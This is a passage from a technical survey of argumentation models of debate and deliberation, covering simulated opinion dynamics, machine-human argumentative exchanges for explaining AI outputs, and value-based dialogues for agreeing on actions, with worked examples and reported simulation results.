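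Real participants don't learn arguments at random either. Thieyre, Beynier and colleagues (2024) study how the order in which people read arguments affects which central ones they find acceptable. Their setting is Kialo, an online debate platform where a debate can have too many arguments for an average user to read. If most readers start in the same place, they will tend to know the same arguments and miss the same ones, unlike the simulated agents, who drew theirs independently.

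The agents and the public system also use the same semantics, and the choice of semantics affects the outcome. At the end of the two-agent debate, the h-categoriser gives the issue 3/7, while the grounded extension would reject it because nobody attacks $b$. The agents also don't coordinate. Agents 1 and 2 could have avoided overshooting in the first round by agreeing on who would speak first. A coalition could also divide up its arguments or hold some back.

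Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues want to know how a platform would behave if its agents followed these rules. They do not claim that people argue this way. They hoped to replace some of the correlations with proofs and to extend the results to other gradual semantics. When Bonzon returned to the model in 2024, she reported the same correlations and no proofs.

By assumption, an agent who knows no arguments gives the issue a score of 1, meaning complete acceptance. All arguments are attacks, so an agent can defend the issue only by attacking its attackers. Dupuis de Tarlé (2023), in *A Gradual Semantic to Model Opinion using Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, addressed this by allowing support as well as attack, so that an agent can start from a neutral score of 0.5.

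The choice of semantics then becomes a problem. Under the Euler-based semantics, which satisfies many desirable principles, an argument's score never falls below the square of its starting weight. With a starting weight of 0.5, no agent could score the issue below 0.25, however many objections it knew. Support would also count for more than attack. One supporter of full strength raises the score from 0.5 to 0.68, but one such attacker lowers it only to 0.37. In a debate, this would bias every agent towards acceptance for reasons unrelated to the arguments. Dupuis de Tarlé therefore proposes a new semantics, based on a logistic function, that treats support and attack symmetrically and allows scores arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. The paper leaves open how such agents would debate.

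### Bias in what agents say

In her slides *Debates and Democracy*, Dupuis de Tarlé summarises the 2022 study as showing that confirmation bias influences the outcome of a debate and how far opinions converge. That is plausible, but the correlations don't establish it. In the learning simulations, $p_{\text{against}}$ was always 0.1 below $p_{\text{favour}}$, with a minimum of zero. The simulations therefore varied how readily agents learned any argument, but barely varied the bias. Measuring the effect of bias would require varying the difference between the two probabilities while holding their average fixed.

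In a later model, bias affects which arguments agents produce rather than how they receive the arguments of others. *An Agent-Based Model of MySide Bias in Scientific Debates* (Dupuis de Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues, 2024) simulates scientists choosing between two research programmes, such as continental drift and a rival theory. Each programme consists of the same number of central arguments, which the scientists attack or defend with further arguments. Each scientist prefers the programme with more central arguments in the grounded extension of their own framework. Myside bias makes scientists more likely to produce arguments for their own side than against it.

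Biased communities were less successful than unbiased ones at finding the better programme, but they were also less polarised. According to the slides, the bias also made a consensus more likely to last. So a group's agreement, even if it lasts, is poor evidence that the group has argued well. A shared standard that filtered out weak arguments reduced the damage, as did an even split between the two camps at the start.

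## Exchanging reasons for and against between two or more agents

In the model of Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues, agents differ only in which arguments they know. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) lets agents also differ in how much weight they give an argument. In these *argumentative exchanges*, every agent learns everything the others say, but an exchange can still end without agreement. Rago, Li and Toni designed the model to explain the outputs of AI systems. If a program advises a user against a film and the user disagrees, the two trade reasons until one changes sides or neither has more to add.

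### How an exchange proceeds

Each agent has a private quantitative bipolar framework and a gradual semantics, which may differ between agents. An agent's *stance* on the issue is negative if the issue's strength is below 0.5, neutral at 0.5, and positive above 0.5. Agents are in conflict when their stances differ. This measure is coarse, since agents at 0.49 and 0.51 are in conflict but agents at 0.51 and 1 are not.

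The public framework starts with the issue alone. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The agent whose turn it is adds attacks or supports from its private framework to the public one, along with any new arguments they involve. It may also pass.
2. All other agents add these attacks, supports and arguments to their private frameworks.
3. Each agent chooses its own base score for every argument that is new to it. The scores of arguments it already knew stay the same.
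4. Each agent recomputes the strengths and announces its stance on the issue.

An exchange is *resolved* when all the agents' stances first match. It is *unresolved* if the agents are in conflict after every step. Agents cannot withdraw or repeat a contribution.

Agents announce their stances but keep their scores and strengths private. The public framework has no scores either, so the issue has no public value that agents could accept as a compromise. The conflict can end only if at least one agent changes its mind.

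### The same exchange with different scores

The running example of Rago and colleagues is abstract, but its numbers suit the dispute about the film:

| Argument | Role | Machine's base score | Human's base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e$: the film is worth watching | issue | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| $a$: the plot is weak | attacks $e$ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| $b$: the acting is good | supports $e$ | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| $c$: critics found the ending rushed | supports $a$ | 0.6 | doesn't know it |
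| $d$: the plot makes sense on a second viewing | attacks $a$ | doesn't know it | 0.6 |
| $f$: the lead actor won a prize for the role | supports $b$ | doesn't know it | 0.5 |

Both agents use DF-QuAD. Let $\tau$ be an argument's base score, $v^-$ the strength of its attacker and $v^+$ the strength of its supporter, with 0 for a missing one. (No argument here has more than one of each.) The argument's strength is

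$$s = \begin{cases} \tau - \tau\,(v^- - v^+) & \text{if } v^- \ge v^+, \\ \tau + (1-\tau)\,(v^+ - v^-) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For the machine, $c$ raises $a$ to $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.92$, so $e$ has strength $0.7 - 0.7 \times (0.92 - 0.4) = 0.336$. For the human, $d$ lowers $a$ to 0.32 and $f$ raises $b$ to 0.6, so $e$ has strength $0.6 + 0.4 \times (0.6 - 0.32) = 0.712$. The machine's stance is negative and the human's is positive.

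First the machine contributes the attack from $a$ and the human contributes the support from $b$. Both already knew these, so nothing changes. The machine then contributes $c$, and the human has to decide how much it counts:

| Human's base score for $c$ | Human's strength for $a$ | Human's strength for $e$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.648 | still in conflict |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.432 | resolved, both negative |

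(Rago and colleagues print 0.32 for $a$ in the first case, but their value for $e$ requires 0.48.) The human changes sides if it scores $c$ above about 0.56, so the machine's own score of 0.6 would have been enough.

If the human scores $c$ at 0.2, it still has two arguments that the machine hasn't heard. Suppose it now contributes $d$ and then $f$. Both agents then have the same six arguments with the same attacks and supports. Whether they agree depends on the machine's scores for the two arguments it has learned:

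| Machine's base scores for $d$ and $f$ | Its strength for $e$ after $d$ | After $f$ | Human's strength for $e$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.648 | resolved, both positive |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.392 | 0.648 | stalled |

In the second run, the agents have told each other everything, use the same semantics and agree on every attack and support, but they still disagree about the film because they have private scores. With Dung's grounded extension, full disclosure guaranteed agreement because it left nothing for the agents to judge differently.

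### When an attack sounds like support

Rago and colleagues assume that agents who know the same two arguments never disagree about whether one attacks or supports the other. *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) drops this assumption. In its example, one agent wants to eat at a pizzeria because people recommend it highly. The second agent objects that the pizza has pineapple on it. The first agent likes pineapple, so it records the objection as a support and, if anything, becomes keener to go. The exchange ends unresolved, although both agents have heard both arguments.

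Kori and colleagues use such exchanges to explain why a classifier assigned an image to one class and not another. One agent argues for the classifier's first choice and the other for its second choice, using visual features as arguments. Kori and colleagues tested two types of classifier on images of animal faces and human faces. When the classifiers had learned from correct labels, the agents reached agreement on 24% to 57% of images. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the agents agreed more often in every case, on 44% to 90% of images, so more agreement was a sign of a worse classifier. The researchers expected this, because wrong labels blur the features that distinguish the classes, and one agent's arguments then also contain information about the other's class.

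### Choosing what to say next

In the film example, the human could have contributed $f$ before $d$. Rago and colleagues define three ways for an agent to choose:

- A *shallow* agent contributes its strongest direct supports of the issue, or direct attacks on it, all at once and up to a fixed number. Most existing explanation methods work in a similar way.
- A *greedy* agent contributes one argument at a time. It picks the strongest one that helps its side, even if that argument bears on the issue only through other arguments.
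- A *counterfactual* agent also contributes one at a time, but first works out how each candidate would change the issue's strength in the public framework if everyone used its own scores. It picks the argument with the largest effect in its favour.

After the machine has contributed $c$ and the human has scored it at 0.2, a greedy human picks $d$, which has strength 0.6, over $f$, which has 0.5. A counterfactual human picks $f$, because it expects $f$ to raise the issue's strength by 0.24 and $d$ by only 0.216. If the machine gives learnt arguments the human's own scores, $f$ raises the machine's strength for $e$ to 0.546 and resolves the conflict immediately, while $d$ raises it only to 0.42. The greedy choice only delays the resolution, because a greedy human would contribute $f$ on its next turn and the machine would reach 0.63. Rago and colleagues nevertheless present this as a case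 where the greedy choice fails.

### What the formal properties rule out

An argument is *pro* if some path from it to the issue contains an even number of attacks, and *con* if some path contains an odd number. In the film example, $b$, $d$ and $f$ are pro, and $a$ and $c$ are con. An argument with several paths to the issue can be both. Rago and colleagues use these terms in two of their five properties:

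| Property | What it rules out | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| connectedness | public arguments with no link to the rest | always |
| acyclicity | circular reasoning in the public framework | always |
| contributor irrelevance | different final stances when the same agents end with the same public framework | always, according to the paper |
| resolution representation | a resolved exchange in which a stance rose without any public pro argument, or fell without any public con argument | if the exchange is resolved and all agents use DF-QuAD |
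| conflict representation | a stalled exchange with public arguments for only one side | if the exchange is unresolved, both agents contributed something, and both are greedy, or both are counterfactual and use DF-QuAD |

The first two hold by definition, and they restrict what agents can hold and contribute. Every argument in a *private* framework must also have a path to the issue, so in the case against Alex, the agent who knew that the witness was unreliable but hadn't heard the testimony could not hold that argument. Nor can agents discover a new attack between one agent's argument and another's, since they can contribute only links that they already have.

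Contributor irrelevance needs the extra assumption that an agent's scores for learnt arguments don't depend on who contributed them or when. The proof treats the agent's final framework as determined by its initial framework and the public one, which is true only under this assumption. But Rago and colleagues also suggest that scores may reflect trust in the contributor. Suppose the machine and a friend of the human both know $c$, and the human would score it 0.2 if the machine contributed it and 1 if the friend did. The public framework could be the same in both cases, but the human would end up with a positive stance in one and a negative stance in the other.

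Resolution representation is a weak requirement, because a single public argument on the right side satisfies it, however feeble the argument and whether or not it changed the agent's mind. Conflict representation fails if a shallow machine lists its reasons to a human who says nothing, because an observer then sees an unresolved conflict but only one side's arguments.

None of the properties guarantees that an exchange will be resolved.

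### Simulating a machine and a human

To find out how often exchanges are resolved, Rago and colleagues simulated 1,000 exchanges for each combination of settings. Each exchange began with a conflict and used a random graph of 30 arguments, with half the links attacks and half supports. The machine and the human each knew 15 of the arguments. They had random base scores and used a semantics drawn at random from four.

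The simulated human gave random scores to the arguments it learned, and Rago and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from these scores to represent confirmation bias. This bias affects how much a learned argument counts, whereas the bias in Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues' model affected whether an agent learned the argument. The machine gave every learned argument the same score. Under DF-QuAD, an argument with a score of 0 has no effect unless something supports it. An argument with a score of 1 that nothing attacks reduces the strength of any argument it attacks to 0, unless the target has supporters.

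The table shows the main results. Multiplying the share of exchanges resolved by the share of those that the machine won gives the two columns on who changed sides:

| Machine | Human | Machine's score for learnt arguments | Human's bias | Resolved | Human changed sides | Machine changed sides | Contributions per resolved exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shallow, up to 1 argument | silent | – | 0 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% | 1 |
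| shallow, up to 4 | silent | – | 0 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 0% | 3.2 |
| shallow, up to 4 | silent | – | −0.2 | 8.6% | 8.6% | 0% | 3.3 |
| greedy | counterfactual | 0 | −0.2 | 18.8% | 14.9% | 3.9% | 7.2 |
| greedy | counterfactual | 0.5 | −0.2 | 42.2% | 13.3% | 28.9% | 6.7 |
| greedy | counterfactual | 1 | −0.2 | 55.5% | 11.3% | 44.2% | 5.2 |
| counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.5 | −0.2 | 48.4% | 20.1% | 28.3% | 7.4 |

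Rago and colleagues tested five hypotheses, all of which held at least in part.

The first was that a shallow machine resolves more conflicts if it is allowed to give more reasons. This was true up to three reasons, but allowing more than three made no clear difference. The second was that confirmation bias makes resolution rarer. The resolution rate fell steadily, from 13.9% without bias to 5.3% with a bias of −0.4. The paper reports the first two drops, to 11.2% and then 8.6%, as significant at the 1% level. For independent samples of 1,000, the printed rates would give p-values of about 0.07 and 0.05, although reusing the same frameworks may have allowed a more sensitive test. The overall fall is much too large to be due to chance.

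The third hypothesis was that a greedy machine facing a human who answers back resolves more conflicts than a shallow machine facing a silent human. The greedy machine did resolve more, 18.8% against 8.6%, but most of the gain seems to come from contributing more arguments. When it was limited to three arguments, it resolved 9.8%, which was not significantly higher than the shallow machine's rate.

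The fourth was that a machine that gives more credence to the human's arguments resolves more conflicts with fewer contributions, but persuades the human in a smaller share of them. This held, except that the fall in contributions was significant only when the machine's score for learnt arguments rose from 0.5 to 1. The extra agreement came entirely from the machine giving way. As the score rose from 0 to 1, the share of exchanges in which the machine changed sides rose from 4% to 44%, while the share in which the human did fell slightly. A designer could therefore raise the resolution rate by building a machine that accepts whatever users tell it.

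The last hypothesis was that a counterfactual machine does better than a greedy one. The counterfactual machine resolved 48.4% of conflicts and the greedy one 42.2%, and here the whole gain came from persuading the human. About half of the counterfactual machine's contributions were the best available for shifting the human's view, compared with 37.5% of the greedy machine's. So the strongest argument is often a poor choice, because it may bear on a part of the graph that hardly affects the issue.

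Even the most credulous machine left 44.5% of conflicts unresolved. Some of these may have been impossible to resolve by persuading one of the agents, because one of the four semantics, the Euler-based one, sets a lower limit on strengths. An agent that uses it and gives the issue a base score above about 0.71 can never adopt a negative stance, whatever arguments it receives. The rates also depend on random graphs and scores, and no people took part.

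### Winning by choosing what to reveal

Rago and colleagues assume that agents are truthful, meaning that they contribute only attacks and supports they hold. Agents may still withhold information, and greedy and counterfactual agents always do, because they mention only what they expect to help their own side.

In the film example, the human's choice of argument can decide the outcome. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are public, it is the human's turn, and each agent gives any argument it learns the same score as the other agent does. If the human contributes $f$, the machine's strength for $e$ rises to 0.546 and both agents recommend the film. If the human contributes $d$, the machine's strength for $e$ reaches only 0.42, and the machine replies with $c$. The human's strength for $e$ then falls to 0.48, and both agents reject the film. A greedy human and a counterfactual human would both make the losing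 choice, $d$, because by the human's own scores it is the stronger argument and has the larger effect.

Both exchanges count as resolved, but neither agreement would hold if all six arguments were public. The human would then be at 0.48 and the machine at 0.63, so they would have swapped sides and still be in conflict. Ending an exchange at the first agreement favours whichever agent is first to make an argument that persuades the other.

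The properties don't prevent this. Contributor irrelevance applies only to exchanges that end with the same public framework, and these two end with different ones. Conflict representation applies only to stalled exchanges. Both exchanges satisfy resolution representation, since each has a public argument on the winning side.

It is also hard to guarantee that an agreement will last as more arguments come in. In *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues*, Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik (2026) study whether an argument's strength stays above a threshold during a debate or keeps crossing it. They can rule out crossings only in simple cases, such as when no new argument attacks or supports an old one. In one of their examples, steadily strengthening one argument first raises the strength of the argument under discussion and then lowers it.

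One remedy is to require agents to say everything relevant. Fan and Toni (2015) call such agents "thorough" in *Mechanism Design for Argumentation-based Information-seeking and Inquiry*. An argument that is admissible in a dialogue between thorough agents is also admissible in the framework that combines everything they know. Requiring thoroughness removes the advantage of withholding, but it doesn't guarantee agreement when agents keep private scores, as in the film example.

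Another approach is to choose rules that give agents a reason to be honest. In *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008), agents reveal arguments simultaneously, a central rule computes the grounded extension, and each agent wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible. An agent may then gain by hiding an argument. For example, if one of its three arguments attacks the other two and no other agent attacks any of them, revealing all three gets one accepted, while hiding the attacker gets two accepted. Rahwan and Larson identify exactly which graphs make revealing everything the best strategy whatever the others do. Working out what to hide can be difficult, however. According to *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013), choosing which arguments to play is NP-complete in a related game where neither player knows the other's arguments.

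A judge can use selective presentation to identify the better-supported side. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who asks two opposed economists for four historical examples each about the effects of minimum wages. One economist has 32 genuine examples and the other has eight, so both can supply four. The politician could announce a random ranking of all possible sets of four examples and promise to side with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The better-supported economist can choose from 35,960 sets and the other from 70, so the wrong side wins about 0.2% of the time.

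This works because the politician can check every example and the right side has many more of them. Heckett and Conitzer prove that when debaters don't know each other's evidence, the best possible error rate can in general fall only in proportion to the ratio between the two sides' options. Deciding whether any rule always picks the right side is NP-complete. The method favors the side with more options, so it would be little help in the dispute about the film, where the agents disagree about how much each argument should count.

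## Agreeing on an action without agreeing on values

The human and the machine who argued about the film gave the same arguments different scores, and nothing in the model explained why. One common explanation is that people care about different things. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* gives the example of an income tax dispute. One person wants to raise the tax to promote equality, and the other opposes the increase because they think enterprise should be rewarded. Each can accept that the other's argument is sound and still keep their own position, because they rank equality and enterprise differently.

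*Value-based frameworks* capture such disputes by letting each agent ignore an attack if the agent ranks the target's value above the attacker's. If every cycle of attacks involves at least two values, each strict ranking of the values breaks all the cycles, and the remaining attacks yield exactly one preferred extension. Kampik and Nieves used these frameworks to measure how far a group's agreement can rise or fall.

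Agents who rank values in opposite orders can still accept the same arguments. Bench-Capon's *Agreeing to Differ* gives an example in which $a$ attacks $b$, $b$ attacks $c$, $c$ attacks $d$, and $d$ attacks $a$. If $a$ and $c$ promote one value and $b$ and $d$ another, agents with one ranking accept $\{a,c\}$ and agents with the other accept $\{b,d\}$. But if $a$ and $b$ promote one value and $c$ and $d$ the other, both groups accept $\{a,c\}$. Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if agents accept it under every ranking.

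Members of a group can agree on an action without accepting the same arguments, as long as the arguments they each accept support that action. In *Agreeing what to do* (2010), Black and Atkinson designed a dialogue for two agents who share a goal but rank values differently, and who want to agree on how to achieve the goal.

### Arguments for and against actions

An argument has the form $\langle a, p, v, s \rangle$, meaning that action $a$ would achieve the goal $p$ and thereby promote the value $v$ (if $s$ is $+$) or demote it (if $s$ is $-$). Each agent builds its arguments from a private model of what the available actions lead to and which values they affect. Black and Atkinson assume that the agents have already settled any factual disputes, so they argue only about which action to choose.

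The attacks follow from standard critical questions about proposals, such as whether another action would achieve the same goal or whether the action has a bad side effect:

- An argument against an action attacks every argument for that action, and nothing attacks it back.
- Arguments for different actions attack each other.
- Arguments for the same action attack each other if they promote different values.

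Black and Atkinson justify the last rule by saying that, although both arguments support the same action, they give competing reasons for it, and an agent may accept one reason but not the other.

An objection succeeds if the agent ranks its value at least as high as the value of its target. When two arguments attack each other, only the attack on the argument with the lower-ranked value succeeds, so the agent can accept two arguments for different actions if they promote the same value. The agent first rejects every argument for an action that faces a successful objection. Of the remaining arguments for actions, it accepts those whose value it ranks highest. An action is *agreeable* if the agent accepts at least one argument for it.

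Agents therefore never combine the weight of several reasons, so three modest advantages of a restaurant can't outweigh one objection that the agent considers more important than any one of them. Black and Atkinson mention this but don't address it, because how to combine several arguments for one conclusion is an unsolved problem.

### Moves and strategy

One agent opens the dialogue by naming the goal. The agents then take turns asserting an argument, agreeing to an action or offering to close. Neither may assert an argument that either agent has already used. An agent may agree to an action that the other has argued for or has just agreed to, but it must add a new argument before agreeing to the same action again. The dialogue succeeds when both agents agree to the same action in consecutive moves, and fails when both offer to close in consecutive moves.

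On each turn, an agent does the first of these things that it can:

1. agree to an action that it finds agreeable;
2. assert an argument for an action that it finds agreeable;
3. assert an objection to a proposed action that it doesn't find agreeable;
4. offer to close.

It re-evaluates its private framework whenever it hears a new argument.

### Choosing a restaurant

Black and Atkinson imagine colleagues at a conference who want to have dinner together. Call two of them Anna and Ben. They can go to an Italian or a Chinese restaurant, and they know different things about each:

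| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of values | distance > Anna's enjoyment > cost > Ben's enjoyment | cost > Ben's enjoyment > Anna's enjoyment > distance |
| For the Italian | it is near; it is cheap; Anna would enjoy it | |
| Against the Italian | | Ben wouldn't enjoy it |
| For the Chinese | | it is cheap; Ben would enjoy it |
| Against the Chinese | Anna wouldn't enjoy it | |

The dialogue can run like this:

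| Move | Speaker | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | opens the dialogue about dinner |
| 2 | Ben | the Chinese is cheap |
| 3 | Anna | the Italian is cheap |
| 4 | Ben | agrees to the Italian |
| 5 | Anna | agrees to the Italian |

Ben's argument doesn't persuade Anna, who cares more about distance and knows that the Italian is near. She replies that the Italian is cheap, although that is not her own reason for wanting it. Ben ranks cost above his enjoyment, so his objection to the Italian fails and he accepts Anna's argument. They agree on the Italian, Anna because it is near and Ben because it is cheap, and neither needs to know how the other ranks the values.

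If Anna had said at move 3 that the Italian was near, Ben would not have been persuaded, and the dialogue would have taken longer. The agreement would also hold if both agents knew all seven arguments, because the Italian would still be the only restaurant that both find agreeable. The Chinese would be better for Ben, since both restaurants are cheap and he would enjoy it more, but his evaluation doesn't use lower-ranked values to break ties.

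### An agreement the agents miss

Black and Atkinson prove that every dialogue ends, because the agents have finitely many arguments and can't repeat them. Any action the agents agree on is agreeable to both, given what each knows at that point. If some action is agreeable to both when the dialogue ends, the dialogue ends in agreement.

The agents may know too little. One of the paper's examples has a single possible action and four values. Suppose the action is to eat at a fish restaurant. Anna ranks a good view first, then cost, distance and novelty. Ben ranks novelty first, then cost, distance and the view. Anna knows that the restaurant would be new to them but is expensive. Ben knows that it is near and has a good view.

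At first, only Ben finds the restaurant agreeable. Suppose he proposes it because it is near. Anna cares more about cost, so she objects that it is expensive. Ben also ranks cost above distance and the view, so her objection defeats both of his arguments, and the dialogue stalls. If they had told each other everything, both would have gone, Anna for the view and Ben for the novelty.

Each of them had the argument the other needed, but the strategy allows agents to argue only for actions they find agreeable. Anna never mentioned the novelty because the restaurant was never agreeable to her, and Ben couldn't mention the view once her objection had changed his mind. If he had started with the view, Anna would have agreed immediately.

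The dialogue stalls even more easily when neither agent finds any action agreeable at the start. Neither makes a proposal, and because agents can object only to proposals, the dialogue ends without any arguments, even if pooling their knowledge would have revealed an action acceptable to both.

### Guessing what the other agent cares about

Ben would have done better with some idea of Anna's values. In *Choosing persuasive arguments for action*, Black and Atkinson (2011) give each agent a model of the other. An agent's *winning value* is the value promoted by the arguments it accepts for actions. An agent has at most one winning value, which may not be its top-ranked value, because objections may have defeated every argument that promotes a higher one. The speaker rates from 0 to 1 how strongly it believes each value is the listener's winning value, then chooses the argument whose value has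 the highest rating.

In the paper's example, two agents, whom we can again call Anna and Ben, are planning a Saturday together. Anna now ranks company first, then distance, variety and money, and Ben ranks them in the reverse order. Anna starts with estimates of 1 for company, 0.9 for distance, and 0.8 for both variety and money.

| Anna proposes | Ben replies | Anna's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| a restaurant, for the company | it is too far away | company falls from 1 to 0.8 |
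| a picnic, because it is near | they had one recently | distance falls from 0.9 to 0.7 |
| a picnic, because it is cheap | agrees | |

Ben may refuse even if Anna guessed right, because he prefers some other action for now, and an objection that she hasn't yet mentioned might put him off that action. The estimate therefore falls by only 0.1 if she still has unused objections and further arguments that promote the same value. It falls by more if she lacks one of these, and to 0 if she lacks both. (By this rule the estimate for distance should have dropped to 0 in the example, since Anna had no other argument from distance and no objections, but her next move would have been the same.) The rule only lowers estimates, and Black and Atkinson leave open when an agent should raise one.

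A correct model provably guarantees success if some action is agreeable to both agents under full disclosure and, at some point in the dialogue, is also agreeable to an agent who knows what the other's winning value would be under full disclosure. Knowing that value is a demanding requirement, because the value depends on arguments that neither agent has seen in full.

Nor does success guarantee a good choice. In another of the paper's examples, again with details added, Anna and Ben are choosing between a pizzeria and a steakhouse:

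| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of values | cost > food > distance > quiet | quiet > food > distance > cost |
| Knows | the pizzeria is near; the steakhouse is noisy | the steakhouse has excellent food; it is expensive |

Ben recommends the steakhouse for its food, and Anna agrees. Each leaves out a drawback they hardly mind themselves, Anna the noise and Ben the price. If they disclosed everything, both would reject the steakhouse, Anna for its price and Ben for its noise, and both would accept the pizzeria.

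Neither agent has misled the other on purpose. The strategy never lets an agent object to an action it finds agreeable. Black and Atkinson accept that the strategy is unsuitable where the outcome must be the best possible, but suggest that it may be enough where agents simply need to agree on something.

Sometimes agents cannot agree, whichever arguments they choose. If Anna's only argument is for one action and promotes her favourite value, and Ben's only argument is for another action and promotes his, neither will give way. Black and Atkinson suggest a further dialogue in which agents bargain over their value rankings. If one ranks the values $v_1 > v_2 > v_3$ and the other $v_3 > v_2 > v_1$, both could move $v_2$ to the top and then agree on an action that promotes it. Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, use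 no dialogue and instead place everyone's reasons in a single framework. The decision depends on whether one person's reason outweighs another's, not on how many reasons each side has.

### Does arguing beat simply comparing preferences?

The dialogue can both miss good agreements and produce bad ones, which raises the question of how often it does better than no argument at all. *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system* (Black and Bentley, 2011) compares the 2011 system, apparently without the model of the other agent's values, with *consensus-forming*. In consensus-forming, each agent lists the actions it finds agreeable at the start, and the group takes whatever appears on both lists.

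The experiments varied the number of actions and the number of values from 2 to 10 in steps of 2. For each combination, they varied the number of arguments from 2 to the maximum, which is twice the number of actions times the number of values, because every action can promote or demote every value. The program drew arguments and rankings at random and gave each agent half of the arguments, with no overlap. Each setting had 1,000 runs, about 1.8 million in total.

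Black and Bentley scored each outcome using the framework that contains both agents' arguments, evaluated under each agent's own ranking. An outcome scored 3 if both agents would accept the action in that framework, 2 if only one would, 1 if neither would, and 0 if the agents had reached no agreement. If consensus-forming returned several actions, the lowest-scoring one counted.

Consensus-forming failed more than half the time at every setting, while up to 90% of dialogues succeeded. Successful dialogues were also more likely than successful attempts at consensus to produce an action both agents would accept under full disclosure. Consensus-forming scored higher than the dialogue in fewer than 3% of runs. With only two actions to choose from, however, the two methods tied more often than the dialogue won, so the extra time and computation that arguing takes may not be worthwhile.

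In every run where consensus-forming succeeded, the dialogue did too. Black and Bentley suspected that this always happens but didn't prove it, though the proof is fairly short. Suppose that both agents find the Italian restaurant agreeable at the start. An agent raises objections only when it has run out of arguments for actions it finds agreeable, so the dialogue begins with proposals. If the agent hearing a proposal finds the action agreeable, both agents agree on it. Otherwise, the new argument is too weak to change what that agent finds agreeable. Both agents therefore still find the Italian agreeable until they reach an agreement. If they don't agree on another action first, one will propose the Italian and the other will agree before either raises an objection.

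The dialogue could not have had a lower success rate than consensus-forming, so only the size of the gap is informative. Its score can still be lower, because the agents may agree on a different action before anyone mentions the one on both lists.

The scoring also favours the dialogue, since it ranks any agreement above none. The steakhouse would earn 1 point even though neither Anna nor Ben would choose it with all the facts, and a group facing an irreversible decision might prefer not to make one. When the agents together had more than about 80% of the possible arguments (95% with only two values), an outcome they reached by either method was likely to be one that neither would accept under full disclosure. When they have all the possible arguments, every argument that an action promotes a value is matched by an objection that it demotes the same value, and ties are resolved in favour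 of the objection. No action is then agreeable to anyone who knows all the arguments, but agents who each know half of them can still agree on one.

### Why similar agents agree less often

Black and Bentley always gave the two agents entirely different arguments. In *Arguing from similar positions*, Murphy, Black and Luck (2016) repeated the simulation but varied how many arguments the agents shared. After dealing out the arguments, they copied a fraction of each agent's arguments to the other, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At 1, both agents knew the same arguments.

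More similar agents agreed less often at nearly every setting. With ten actions and ten values, the correlation between similarity and the success rate was −0.96. The effect grew with the number of values. When Murphy and colleagues compared dialogues in which the agents held the same total number of arguments, the gap in success rate between no overlap and complete overlap was at most about 15 percentage points with two values and almost 50 with ten.

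An argument can change an agent's mind only if the agent hasn't heard it before. When two agents have different arguments, each keeps changing which actions the other finds agreeable, so they have many chances to find one that suits both. If their arguments are identical, neither can tell the other anything new, so their dialogue succeeds only when plain consensus-forming would have succeeded too.

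The correlation probably overstates the effect because it uses success rates averaged over all numbers of arguments, and copying arguments also increases the number each agent knows. With complete overlap, these averages include dialogues where both agents know nearly every possible objection and agreement is almost impossible. The comparison at equal totals avoids this problem and still shows a large effect.

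More agreement isn't necessarily better, either. Agents who share no arguments may agree because neither has heard the other's objections, as Anna and Ben did about the steakhouse. When fully informed agents with identical arguments fail to agree, it is because their rankings lead to different choices. Murphy and colleagues counted agreements but did not rate their quality, so better-informed agents may not have wanted some of the lost agreements.

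They varied only how similar the agents' arguments were, and did not test whether agents with similar *rankings* agree more often, which seems likely. Both simulations also used random arguments, with objections as common as recommendations, and it is unclear how closely real deliberations resemble these.

### Judging proposals in public

Anna and Ben each judged a proposal's status privately, so they never had to state it. In the framework of Kok and colleagues, whose three agents chose between a pizzeria, a bistro and a pub, the dialogue gives each proposal a public status. Every proposal starts a tree of replies, and every reply either attacks or surrenders to one earlier move. Asking for a reason counts as an attack. A move stands if all agents have surrendered to it or if no attacking reply to it stands.

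A relevance rule keeps the discussion on topic. The strict form allows only attacks that change whether the proposal stands. A weaker form also allows attacks that create or remove one of several ways of defending the proposal. After the second agent defended the bistro by praising its steaks, the weaker rule let the third agent add that the seafood was good too. Under the strict rule, the third agent could have mentioned the seafood only after somebody attacked the claim about the steaks.

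At the end, each proposal is *justifiable* if it stands, *invalid* if its proposer has withdrawn it, and *defensible* otherwise. In the example, the bistro is justifiable and the other two are defensible. Agents can also state which proposals they prefer, and these preferences may override the classification when the group chooses.

This structure handles any number of agents and gives them a provisional ranking of the options even if they never agree. Black and Atkinson instead require explicit agreement, which ensures that both agents can accept the action but produces no recommendation if the dialogue fails. The reasons agents give also differ. Kok and colleagues require an agent who defends or opposes a proposal to explain how it would achieve or frustrate the shared goal, and they leave arguments about values for an extension.

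Kok, Meyer and colleagues (2012), in *Testing the Benefits of Structured Argumentation in Multi-Agent Deliberation Dialogues*, tested a slightly simplified version of the framework on 1,000 generated scenarios. Agents who argued needed about 26 moves on average, compared with about 14 for agents who could only propose and reject, but they reached outcomes with about twice the combined utility (roughly 10 against 5). Toniolo, Norman and Sycara, in *An Empirical Study of Argumentation Schemes for Deliberative Dialogue*, adapted the same framework to agents with conflicting plans and also found that exchanging arguments resolved conflicts more effectively than just accepting or rejecting proposals.

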